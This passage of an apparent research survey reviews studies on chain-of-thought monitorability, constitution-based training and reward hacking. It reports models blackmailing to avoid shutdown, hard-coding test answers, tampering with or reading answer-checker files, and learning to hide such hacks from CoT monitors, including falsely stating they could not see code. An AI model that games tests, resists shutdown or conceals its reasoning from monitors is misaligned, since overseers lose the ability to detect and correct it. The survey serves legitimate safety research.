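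In one test before the advice training, a model that chose blackmail wrote that shutdown would end its ability to pursue its goal, called the plan an ethical grey area and went ahead. A monitor would have caught this easily. After training, a model in the same scenario listed five options, rejected blackmail as a violation of privacy and accepted the shutdown. Both the behaviour and the explanation are better, but good runs like this one can't show whether the reasoning in the rare bad runs is still as open.

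Answering that question would require comparing the monitor's g-mean² before and after training, which takes many misaligned runs. If 1% of runs are misaligned, a researcher needs about 10,000 runs to collect 100 misaligned ones. Anthropic's released models are a poor substitute for this experiment, partly because graders accidentally saw Claude's reasoning in some training runs.

### Documents and stories

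Developers can also teach a model principles by training it on documents about them, which is how models learn most facts. One model generates articles, reports, podcast transcripts or stories that fit the constitution, and another model is trained to predict each next token in them. This can change behaviour because a model that learns how a certain kind of AI acts may act that way when it takes on that role. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses generated documents to get a model with 27 billion weights to write a particular marker in its outputs. The researchers started with 11 facts about a fictional world and generated 75 types of document for each, including articles and blog posts.

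Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's blackmail came from a gap in its safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on the text about AIs it was trained on, much of it science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this account, although it still misbehaved often when the AI was named Claude.

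The researchers therefore generated documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. The stories describe the characters' motives and thoughts as well as their actions, and many are about difficult everyday conversations. None targeted the test scenarios. The best mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the dataset reached about 350 million tokens.

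Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A model can evidently learn what its developer wants Claude to believe without fully applying it to itself.

The effect also persisted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several versions of a smaller Claude model to avoid harm. The versions that had first been trained on documents behaved better than the others at the start and continued to do so. This was a fairly weak test of whether the effect lasts, because the later training rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described.

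Documents can also describe careful thinking without teaching the model to start every CoT by discussing its principles, though this doesn't establish whether such descriptions help.

Another 2026 experiment addressed this by training a 120-billion-parameter model on documents based on Anthropic's constitution during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Some versions of the documents included explicit deliberation about which values applied, and others did not. The models trained on these documents, with or without the deliberation, all blackmailed less often than a control model, by about 18 percentage points. The difference lasted through ordinary fine-tuning and further training on grade-school mathematics.

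The deliberation made little lasting difference, even though the documents that included it contained nearly twice as many tokens. Immediately after midtraining, models trained on the deliberation were more likely to choose compliant but ethically worse options when values conflicted. The midtraining experiment added deliberation to documents that already explained the principles, while Kutasov and colleagues, who found that reasons matter more than actions, added explanations to demonstrations that had few. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, since more deliberation may add little once a model has a clear account of the principles. The midtraining researchers did not examine whether the deliberation changed the model's own CoT.

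### How later training can override principles

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, note that after fine-tuning, this 120-billion-parameter model did less well when it had to resist pressure or resolve conflicts. Their own experiments looked for conditions under which learned principles fail.

One experiment used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. Some models were trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, with rules such as giving priority to the qualified crew with the fewest jobs that year. Other models were trained on documents about clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. All the models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

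When the two motives later pointed to different crews, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, and repeated the fine-tuning. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having been trained on 190 million tokens about it. Its answers to questions still described the rules correctly and expressed a preference for them over profit.

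The 164 replacements made up two per cent of the examples, but they were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favoured profit. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. Real training could contain a similar imbalance. If honest work and cheating receive the same reward on most tasks, the few tasks where cheating receives more reward could have a disproportionate influence.

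Training on the principles also generalized poorly to rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on five of the charter's seven clauses, it followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains were unreliable, and they shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions. In another test, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

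The reinforcement learning experiment is the most relevant to the CoT. The researchers gave a Gemma 4 model the charter documents and then rewarded it on tasks where both motives led to the same answer. With reasoning turned off, reinforcement learning left almost no difference between this model and one that had not read the charter. With reasoning turned on, the model often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

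A monitor that took the quotations as a sign of the model's motive would have predicted the wrong choice. Training had taught the model to quote the principles in its CoT but did not make its answer depend on them. The setting was simple and invented, and most conditions had only one training run, but the result shows why frequent references to a constitution are weak evidence of good reasoning.

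OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar loss of influence in a more realistic training pipeline. It builds on *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), which found that training on text about misbehaving AIs makes models more likely to misbehave. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behave well, and another on a similar amount in which they behave badly. A third copy received neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

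On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs mostly scored about the same as the copy trained on documents about bad ones, and on agentic tasks the three copies did not differ significantly. Training on bad examples sometimes led to better behaviour than training on good ones. OpenAI suggests that either kind of example may make misalignment more prominent to the model, and adds that such training might make models better at recognising tests rather than better behaved.

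Both companies used more than 300 million tokens, so the amount of text does not explain why Anthropic's results were more encouraging. The documents differed, though, because OpenAI's described fictional choices instead of a constitution. The later training also differed, and Anthropic's rewarded the model for avoiding harm. The choice of test may matter too. Blackmail was one of the few conversation tests on which OpenAI's model did better after training on documents about good AIs than on documents about bad ones, and the 120-billion-weight model's most lasting improvements were on blackmail and direct safety questions. Blackmail rates may be unusually easy to change with documents, which would make them a poor guide to conduct in general.

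### Principles compared with answer checks

Constitution-based and verifier-based signals miss different errors. Suppose a user asks for the price of twelve pens, and the model copies the correct answer, £8, from a stray file but claims to have worked it out. A verifier with an answer key would accept this. A principle of honesty forbids it, but a judge who sees only the response can't detect the lie. If the model instead makes an honest mistake and answers £6, the verifier would reject it, while a judge concerned only with honesty might approve. Neither signal reliably rewards reasoning that is both sound and the actual source of the answer.

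| | Verifier-based signal | Constitution-based signal |
|---|---|---|
| What it can grade | Work that an answer key, test or proof checker can assess | Any response that a model can compare with the principles |
| How much it gives the model to learn from | Usually one verdict per response | One verdict per response in reinforcement learning, or a target for every token in fine-tuning |
| How it generalises | To similar problems where the same methods work | Sometimes to very different situations, but later training can override it |
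| How a model can game it | Guess, exploit a flawed test or tamper with it | Use language that the judge overrates, or recite principles without following them |

The difference in density comes more from the training method than from the principles. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per response, and only about half a bit on average if the model succeeds one time in eight. A verdict on which of two answers better fits a constitution also carries at most one bit. Fine-tuning gives the model far more to learn from because the loss has a term for every token, whether the text is advice, documents or worked mathematics.

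Answer checks, where they exist, are clearly more reliable than judges that interpret principles, because such judges can be biased. A proof checker's result, for example, doesn't depend on the proof's tone. Wang, Liu and colleagues find in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that models used as judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, because their developers train and test them mainly on whether the verdict is right. Such a judge may look accurate on familiar responses but fail on the new ones that reinforcement learning tends to produce. Using the same model to write, rewrite and judge the training data, as some constitution-based methods do, adds the risk that its mistakes go uncorrected.

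The usual contrast between narrow checks and broad principles overstates how clearly they differ in generalisation. In OpenAI's experiment, scores on all the conversation tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, although that training contained no safety data. In the agent and conversation tests, this later training had more effect than the documents. Some of the improvement could come from the model recognising that it was being tested, but learning to solve problems carefully might also help a model follow rules it already knows.

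That experiment, the mathematics fine-tuning of the 120-billion-weight model and the reinforcement learning by Baines and colleagues come closest to testing both signals on one model. All three apply the signals one after the other, so they show how much of the effect of training on principles remains after other training. A direct comparison would train three identical copies of a reasoning model on the same tasks, one with an answer check, one with a constitution-based judge and one with both. Researchers could then measure whether the reasoning steps are correct, whether the answer depends on them and whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour.

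Developers of large models already use both signals, and principles don't make up for a faulty check. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training tasks that encourage it. They argue that a developer also has to make the rewards consistent with the constitution, since otherwise the model learns conflicting lessons from the documents and the tasks.

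## How rewards on the answer alone can make reasoning misleading

Rewarding a model for cheating trains it to cheat. It can also make the model's CoT show no sign of the cheating, even if no grader reads the CoT and nobody wants the model to hide anything.

### Training on a faulty reward

Yan and Hewitt tested this by training pairs of initially identical models on the same prompts with different rewards. In each pair, the control model received a true reward for doing what the prompt asked, while the other received a misspecified reward for doing something else. The base models were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, open-weight models with about 20, 120 and 30 billion weights.

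In the length task, the prompt set a word limit that about nine in ten of the base model's responses already met. In the judging task, the model had to divide a preference score fairly between two answers, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. People had liked both equally, so the true reward favored an even split, while the misspecified reward was highest when the model gave Gemini's answer 0.9. In the coding task, a program had to pass all ten tests to earn the true reward. The ranges in the table cover the three base models.

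| Task | What the misspecified reward pays for | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Exceeding the word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | Favouring Gemini's answer | 0% | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | Passing some tests but not all | 11% to 15% | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

On average, the models with a misspecified reward hacked 87% of the time and the controls 5%. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt and the CoT but not the output. It flagged only 18% of the hacking outputs, and the average g-mean² was 0.13. That is below the 0.25 baseline for random flagging because the monitor missed most of the hacks, although it raised few false alarms. Frontier models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on OpenAI's broad set of monitorability tests, according to *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence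 Settings*.

The CoTs mostly discussed the task in the prompt. In the length task, models planned how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written which answer. The coding results depended on the random seed. In some runs, the gpt-oss models drafted the program in the CoT, where the monitor could see that it was wrong. In others, the CoT shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

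The policy gradient may explain why the old reasoning survives. Suppose a model writes "I must stay under 909 words" as often before long responses as before short ones. The sentence then has an average advantage of zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely, even while making long responses more likely. Because the reward depends only on the answer, it favours neither concealment nor an accurate account of the model's reasoning.

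Many earlier tests induced misbehaviour with a hint in the prompt, so a monitor could succeed by noticing that the CoT repeated the hint. Here, both models in a pair saw the same prompt, so there was no hint to repeat. Replacing the GPT-4.1 mini monitor with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average g-mean² only from 0.04 to 0.13, and it caught no more hacks on the judging task.

Yan and Hewitt tested whether the direct conflict between the prompt and the reward explained this result by repeating the length experiment without the word limit in the prompt. The average g-mean² hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. It fell for two of the models but rose from 0.23 to 0.37 for gpt-oss-120b, whose CoTs listed more topics to cover, which helped the monitor predict a long response.

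Those lists also show that a CoT can influence the answer without helping a monitor detect the problem. Yan and Hewitt gave CoTs from the hacking models to the untrained base models and had the base models write the outputs. The base models exceeded the word limit 85% to 93% of the time, because a response that covered all the listed topics had to be long. In the judging task, the CoTs often ended with the biased scores, which the base models copied. Reading the output as well would not help a monitor much in a single case, because a score of 0.9 for one answer doesn't look suspicious and the bias becomes obvious only over many cases.

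### Hacks that would have happened anyway

The control models also produced some programs that passed only some of the tests, usually because they had made an honest mistake. Yan and Hewitt therefore estimate what share of the hacks the misspecified reward caused:

attributable share = (hack rate with misspecified reward − hack rate with true reward) / hack rate with misspecified reward

For gpt-oss-20b on the coding task, this share is (0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67 ≈ 0.78. Their score is the monitor's detection rate divided by this share, capped at 1. A monitor that flags 39% of the hacks would score 0.39 / 0.78 = 0.5. Guan and colleagues use the same correction for hints.

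The correction is generous. Suppose that 78 of 100 hacks come from the misspecified reward and the other 22 would have happened anyway. If all 39 flags fall among the 78, the monitor has caught half of the hacks that matter. But if 22 of the flags fall on the other hacks, it has caught only 17 of the 78, or about 22%. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the corrected rate is an upper bound on detection of the hacks that an intervention causes. With d for the monitor's detection rate and R for the attributable share, their lower bound is

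lower bound = max(0, (d + R − 1) / R)

The bounds were derived for changes to the prompt, but the same arithmetic works for a change of reward. In the length and judging tasks, the controls never hacked, so R = 1 and the two bounds are equal. On coding, using the lower bound could only worsen the monitor's already poor scores, so the main result does not depend on the choice of bound.

Yan and Hewitt multiply the corrected detection rate by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for each model in the pair. They call the result intervention g-mean², which is the g-mean² reported above. A second score, reward-intent g-mean², measures how well the monitor can tell from the CoT which reward trained the model, whether or not the output is a hack. It averaged 0.17.

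### Silent hacks and persuasive excuses

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found a similar omission in CoT when the reward had a more natural flaw. They trained Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair programs, and rewarded them for passing tests that were visible in the prompt. Correct repairs would have earned the full reward, but the models learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected result for each visible test. The smaller model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its CoT almost never mentioned the tables. In one example, the prompt told the model not to hard-code the test inputs. The model discussed empty inputs and error handling in its CoT, then hard-coded all eight test inputs.

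Jia and colleagues saw a related change under a sound reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems and tested it with wrong hints. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. This seems to conflict with the early gains in monitorability that Xiong and colleagues found in small models, though the two studies used different models and tests.

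A model can also discuss the hack openly in its CoT and argue for it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B on rewards for particular choices, such as taking an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then gave the model a short constitution with instructions to do the opposite. The more they had trained the model, the less it followed the constitution and the more it distorted the principles to justify its trained choice. In one case, it played down the larger payoff by writing, "I may not even need it in a year".

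Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B as the monitor. The monitor often recognised a violation when it saw only the constitution and the final answer, but approved the same answer after reading the CoT. Such cases became more common during training in all five settings. A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled by at most two of about 60 CoTs. Howe and Carroll caution that companies often use small models as monitors to save time and money.

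The set-up encouraged excuses, because the prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles. When the prompt simply told the model to follow the constitution, the model complied more, but compliance still fell with training in most settings. The result also shows a limit of faithfulness as a goal, because a CoT that faithfully reports the bad argument behind the model's answer may still convince a weak monitor.

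### Teaching the model to describe its reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy builds on the observation that their models mostly reasoned about what the prompt mentioned. If the prompt described the actual reward, the CoT might discuss that too. A developer usually doesn't know what is wrong with the reward, so the method, reward description training, infers a description from an ordinary training run:

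1. Every ten training steps, sample responses to 50 questions set aside for this purpose and record their rewards.
2. Take the five questions with the most varied rewards. Show the responses and rewards to a language model, which proposes eight descriptions of what earns a high reward.
3. Put each description in the base model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train the base model again with the description in the prompt for half of the responses to each question. Compute every update as if the description had not been there.

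The last step works like deliberative alignment, with the description in place of the safety specification. Only half of the prompts include the description. When all of them did, nearly every CoT mentioned the reward, whether the response scored well or badly, so training had no contrast to learn from. When only half include it, the responses written with the description tend to score higher, and the update reinforces the reasoning that led to them.

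The inferred descriptions were often accurate. For the judging task, one description was that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality". After training, CoTs for the coding task included lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

The monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. Average intervention g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and reward-intent g-mean² rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The models still hacked 79% of the time, down from 87%. Most of that drop came from gpt-oss-120b on the length task, where its hack rate fell to 45% and monitorability did not improve.

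Intervention g-mean² and reward-intent g-mean² differ mainly because of false alarms, some of which result from how Yan and Hewitt define a hack. Under their definition, a program that fails every test isn't a hack, even if the model planned to write a faulty program and made it more faulty than planned. If the monitor flags that plan, the flag counts as a false alarm and lowers intervention g-mean². For Nemotron on the coding task, intervention g-mean² reached only 0.15, while reward-intent g-mean² reached 0.97.

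The monitor also raised false alarms in the judging task, where the control models were told that a tie earned the most reward regardless of quality, and it flagged their CoTs for following that description. These alarms had some basis, since even the true reward gave credit for a tie on every question.

To see whether the new CoTs guided the output, Yan and Hewitt again gave them to the untrained base models. On the coding task, the base models hacked 28 percentage points more often than with the earlier CoTs. This suggests that the stated plan to write faulty code can influence the program.

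A developer who has an accurate description of the reward could use it to find and fix the fault, which would be better than training a model to disclose its reward hacks. That training, which requires a second reinforcement learning run, is more useful if there are too many faulty tasks to repair, or if the description is accurate enough to guide a model but not accurate enough for a person to spot the fault.

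Inoculation prompting and reward description training both describe the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. Reward description training aims to make the behaviour visible, whereas inoculation prompting is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with that prompt, so that it becomes rarer when the prompt is absent (Africa and Holmes, 2026, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*).

Jia and colleagues kept the prompt and reward the same and changed how each response updates the weights. In their most reliable method, only the computation at CoT positions contributes directly to the weight update. This pushes the model to use the CoT for the work that earns the reward. On the repair task, the models still wrote lookup tables, but they usually wrote them in the CoT first.

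### When the answer also has to look acceptable

Developers often reward answers for looking acceptable as well as for solving the task. Penalties from CoT monitors can teach models to hide their intentions, so OpenAI has proposed training only against monitors that check only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not fully protect the CoT, because penalizing the output can also affect the CoT.

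Penalizing a topic in a model's answers may also lead the model to avoid that topic in its chain of thought (CoT), for two reasons. First, the same weights write the CoT and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid the topic in its answers may avoid it everywhere. Second, the answer depends on the text before it. If the CoT avoids the topic, the answer is more likely to avoid it too and escape the penalty, so training reinforces that kind of CoT.

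The team's earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, gives a simple demonstration with Qwen3-4B. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would activate a detector, and it was penalized each time it used the word "detector" in its answer. In some runs, the model also stopped using the word in its CoT, where there was no penalty.

In a more realistic experiment, researchers gave the model a terminal and a file that checked its answer to a puzzle. They had altered the correct answer stored in the file, so the model could pass only by reading the file or tampering with it. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the CoT, but the pass rate did not fall. The model typically wrote "answer" instead and kept taking the answer from the file.

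Because a penalty on one phrase might just make that phrase less likely everywhere, the researchers replaced it with a penalty from GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the model's explanation of each command but not the command or the CoT. Early in training, the model wrote in its CoT that it was reading the checker. Later, its CoT went back to working on the puzzle and didn't mention the checker. In many outputs, the model wrote that it couldn't see the code, even though it was reading that code in the same turn.

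The penalty reduced the pass rate from 93.8% to 82.6%. Honest work could not pass, so the model was still cheating most of the time. One critic took this drop as a sign that rewards which encourage concealment may not be competitive. But in a single training run four times as long, the CoT revealed even less and the pass rate recovered to 87%, so some of the drop may come from stopping training early.

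### Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning

The note and the discussion under it describe a remedy for each mechanism. The remedy for shared weights is to have one model write the CoT and another write the answer. The team calls the first model the mind and the second the face. In the detector puzzle, this split sometimes kept the word in the CoT, but results varied widely between runs.

Separate models don't remove the other mechanism, because the mind still earns more reward when its CoT leads the face to an acceptable answer. The remedy for this is to split the reward into r_task, for solving the task, and r_look, for the appearance of the output. With g_cot and g_out for the sums of the ∇log π terms over the CoT and output tokens, the usual update is proportional to

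(r_task + r_look) · (g_cot + g_out)

The proposed update removes the product of r_look and g_cot:

r_task · g_cot + (r_task + r_look) · g_out

Suppose two responses both pass by reading the checker, so each gets a task reward of 1. The first mentions the checker in both its CoT and its output and loses 0.5, while the second mentions it in neither. Their total rewards are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75, so the usual update gives the first CoT an advantage of −0.25 and the second +0.25. The proposed update gives both CoTs an advantage of zero and applies the −0.25 and +0.25 only to the outputs. If one model writes both the CoT and the output, learning from the outputs can still change its CoTs, so the remedies work best together.

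Drori and colleagues report that their two mitigations give a better trade-off between monitorability and task performance than regular training (a Pareto improvement), though this doesn't mean that spillover disappears. Using two models, a mind and a face, also takes more computation. The team puts the upper limit at twice the usual amount, and its unoptimised runs with models of equal size took 30% longer.

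### How far the findings carry

The spillover note tested only a model with 4 billion weights, and several researchers who commented on it expect less spillover in larger models. They reason that a small model may treat the CoT and the answer as one continuous response, while a larger one may learn that different rules apply to each. This seems plausible for spillover, but in Yan and Hewitt's experiments with misspecified rewards, gpt-oss-120b was no easier to monitor overall than gpt-oss-20b.

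Yan and Hewitt, like Howe and Carroll, trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Such limited training might change a model's answers but not its habits of reasoning, which would exaggerate the mismatch. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, provides some evidence against this concern. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, which adds the fewest weights, and Yan and Hewitt used rank 32.

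The likely reason is that rewards contain little information. In one of the company's experiments, training used about 320,000 scored responses, and each score provided roughly one bit, while the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-weight model had 3 million weights. Yan and Hewitt's longest runs scored about 100,000 responses, so LoRA's limited capacity probably doesn't explain their results. But Thinking Machines measured rewards and accuracy, and two models with the same accuracy could write very different CoTs. Repeating a few of Yan and Hewitt's runs with full fine-tuning would show whether LoRA affected their results.

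The extreme rewards are a more serious limitation. On every question, Yan and Hewitt's misspecified rewards were lower for doing what the prompt asked than for the hack. Following the prompt received no reward in the length and coding tasks, and in the judging task a fair split received 0.6 instead of the full 1. The spillover experiment with the terminal made honest success impossible. In a company's training runs, most tasks presumably reward honest work, with hacks succeeding on some of them. This could be why Guan and colleagues found no material loss of monitorability in OpenAI's large runs. The repair experiment by Jia and colleagues is closer to ordinary practice, because a correct program would also have received the reward. Even there, the model's reasoning did not mention the hacks.

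None of these studies varied the share of faulty tasks. Howe and Carroll ask whether a dataset with 5% bad examples would have a proportionate effect or no effect. In Baines and colleagues' experiments with an invented shipping clerk, changing 2% of the examples was enough to reverse the model's usual choice. This is a reason for caution, although the result concerned the model's actions, not what its CoT revealed.

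The hacks also required little reasoning. A model can write too much, favour Gemini or copy an answer from a file almost as well without mentioning the hack in its CoT. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* tested a case where the reasoning is harder to omit. It split a detail that could sway a model's choice, such as an airline's treatment of its workers, into a chain of facts that the model had to connect. The monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%, but the CoT still left about half of the changed choices unexplained.

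## Rewards and penalties on the text of the reasoning

Once a developer has a monitor that catches cheating, an obvious next step is to lower the reward whenever the monitor flags a CoT. The monitor's verdict is then a CoT reward, and the model can avoid the penalty either by cheating less or by writing a CoT that the monitor doesn't flag. Developers may also reward CoTs for being shorter, because every token costs money, or for being in the user's language.

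### Penalising what the monitor flags

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) was the first large demonstration of such a penalty. Before adding the penalty, the researchers monitored a frontier model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini while it trained on programming tasks. The model had to add features to existing code and was rewarded when the unit tests (automatic checks on parts of a program) passed. It found two hacks that worked on almost every task. A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the researchers could count how many instances their monitor, GPT-4o, had caught.

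| Hack | Caught from actions and outputs alone | Caught with the CoT as well |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program before all the tests had run | 40% | 93% |
| Raising an error that makes the tests skip themselves | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

Reading the CoT added few false alarms. With the CoT, 77% of flags matched one of the two hacks, compared with 81% without it. Some of the other flags were for different hacks.

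For the penalty experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on similar tasks and let it edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a run as cheating if the tests passed but at least one failed after they undid the model's changes to the tests. When the reward depended only on passing, the model cheated more and more. By halfway through training, GPT-4o caught nearly all of the cheating by reading only the CoT. They trained another model that earned the reward only if the tests passed and GPT-4o did not flag its CoT. This model solved more tasks honestly than the first and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate. GPT-4o now caught almost none of the cheating, so a developer with no other way to detect it would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

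The policy gradient may explain why the benefit came before the concealment. Suppose that 100 attempts at an easy task include 40 honest solutions, 39 open cheats (which the CoT mentions), 1 silent cheat (which it doesn't) and 20 failures. Only the honest solutions and the silent cheat receive the reward, so the average reward is 0.41 and each of those 41 attempts has an advantage of +0.59. Almost all of the reinforcement therefore goes to honest solutions. On a task too hard to solve honestly, there might be 60 open cheats, 1 silent cheat and 39 failures. The average reward is then 0.01, so the silent cheat has an advantage of +0.99 and every other attempt has −0.01. Training on such tasks reinforces only silent cheating, but silent cheating is so rare at first that it takes many updates to become common.

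Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter on finished solutions. They let each model write up to 32 solutions and kept the first one that GPT-4o accepted. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the filtered baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the penalised model's cheating rose quickly, while the filtered baseline's stayed low. Midway through training, however, the filtered baseline often produced no solution that GPT-4o accepted.

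In principle, a developer could apply the penalty and stop before the model starts to conceal its cheating. Baker and colleagues could tell when concealment began only because they had built tasks where cheating was easy to detect without the CoT. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advises developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the CoT, and to treat even light pressure with extreme caution. A company that wants to show users reasoning that complies with its policies can have a second model write a cleaned-up summary.

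The hack in this experiment was easy to carry out without planning, and the monitor could not see the edited tests. Baker and colleagues expect more complex hacks to be harder to hide, at least until models can do more without written reasoning.

Later experiments with smaller models reproduced the pattern. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B short programming problems and rewarded it for passing two visible tests, while a hidden third test checked whether the program was a general solution. When they added a reward for satisfying a CoT monitor, the model hacked less for about 400 steps, then began hacking again without being detected. *Monitorability Is Trainable* used the same set-up to produce a model that hacked 86.3% of the time. The monitor flagged 1.4% of its hacks and 2.9% of its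 other programs, so a flag was weak evidence that a program was not a hack. The researchers picked this checkpoint because it hid its hacks so well, so it shows how far concealment can go rather than what usually happens.

Grading the CoT for quality may not expose the problem. Anwar and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score their final models' CoTs from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, the two grades proposed in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. On the programming problems, adding the monitor's reward raised average coverage from 0.81 to 1.67 and left legibility at 4, but it lowered the monitor's accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to write fuller accounts of legitimate solutions it did not use.

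### Aligned, orthogonal or in conflict

Some CoT rewards should be much safer than a penalty for mentioning hacks. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to identify which ones. Their framework classifies a CoT reward by its effect on the score of a CoT that accurately describes the computation needed to earn a high output reward. The CoT reward is aligned with the output reward if it raises that score, orthogonal if it leaves the score unchanged, and in conflict if it lowers it. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that monitorability will fall only when the two rewards conflict.

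A rule to write the CoT in capitals is orthogonal to almost any output reward. The model can write "FOUR GROUPS OF THREE" as easily as "four groups of three", and a monitor can read either. As explained earlier, a reward for sound steps is aligned with a reward for matching the answer key on a hard problem, and a penalty for mentioning hacks is in conflict with a reward for passing tests that a hack can pass.

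The classification belongs to the pair of rewards, so the same CoT reward can be harmless on one task and harmful on another:

| CoT reward | Output reward | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for mentioning hacks | Tests that only a correct program can pass | Orthogonal |
| Penalty for mentioning hacks | Tests that a hack can also pass | In conflict |
| Bonus for capitals | Almost any | Orthogonal |
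| Bonus for sound steps | A correct answer key, on a problem the model must work out | Aligned |
| Bonus for sound steps | An answer key with a wrong answer in it | In conflict |

In the last case, sound steps lead to an answer that gets no reward, so the model scores highest by writing a sound derivation and then giving the wrong answer that the key accepts.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework by training models on coin-flip and coding tasks with different pairs of rewards. Monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted, as predicted. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which makes sense because the model has to find text that scores well and still helps it produce the output.

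This difficulty gives some protection, but other experiments suggest that the protection may be only temporary. In all three of Anwar and colleagues' environments, the monitor's reward slowed the growth of hacking, but the model still learned both to hack and to fool the monitor. Baker and colleagues' penalised model also cheated less than the baseline but did not stop cheating.

### When shortening removes only repetition

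A length penalty doesn't target any topic, but whether it is orthogonal depends on how much text the model needs. If a model checks the same sum four times in its CoT, it can drop three of the checks and lose nothing. If the penalty leaves too little room for the steps that lead to the answer, the model has to skip some of them, do them internally or do them somewhere else.

Some compression mostly removes repetition. *ExpThink* (2026) reduced the average number of reasoning steps from 218 to 81, and words that mark hesitation or a change of direction, such as "but" and "wait", became 79% less frequent. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The method in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) also mainly cut redundant steps, but it sometimes removed a useful one and turned a right answer into a wrong one. The compressed model also moved its detailed calculations from the CoT to the final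 answer, so a monitor that read only the CoT would see the plan but not the calculations.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its strength. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three kinds on competition mathematics. ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed limit and then checks the answer, so responses already under the limit feel no pressure. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises deviations in either direction. A group length penalty (GLP) compares the responses to one problem with each other, and gives each correct one a bonus in proportion to

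0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

For correct responses of 400, 600, 800 and 1,200 tokens, these terms are +0.5, +0.25, 0 and −0.5. The longest response loses reward even if all four are short, so the pressure to shorten responses continues however short they become. Wrong responses get no bonus for being brief.

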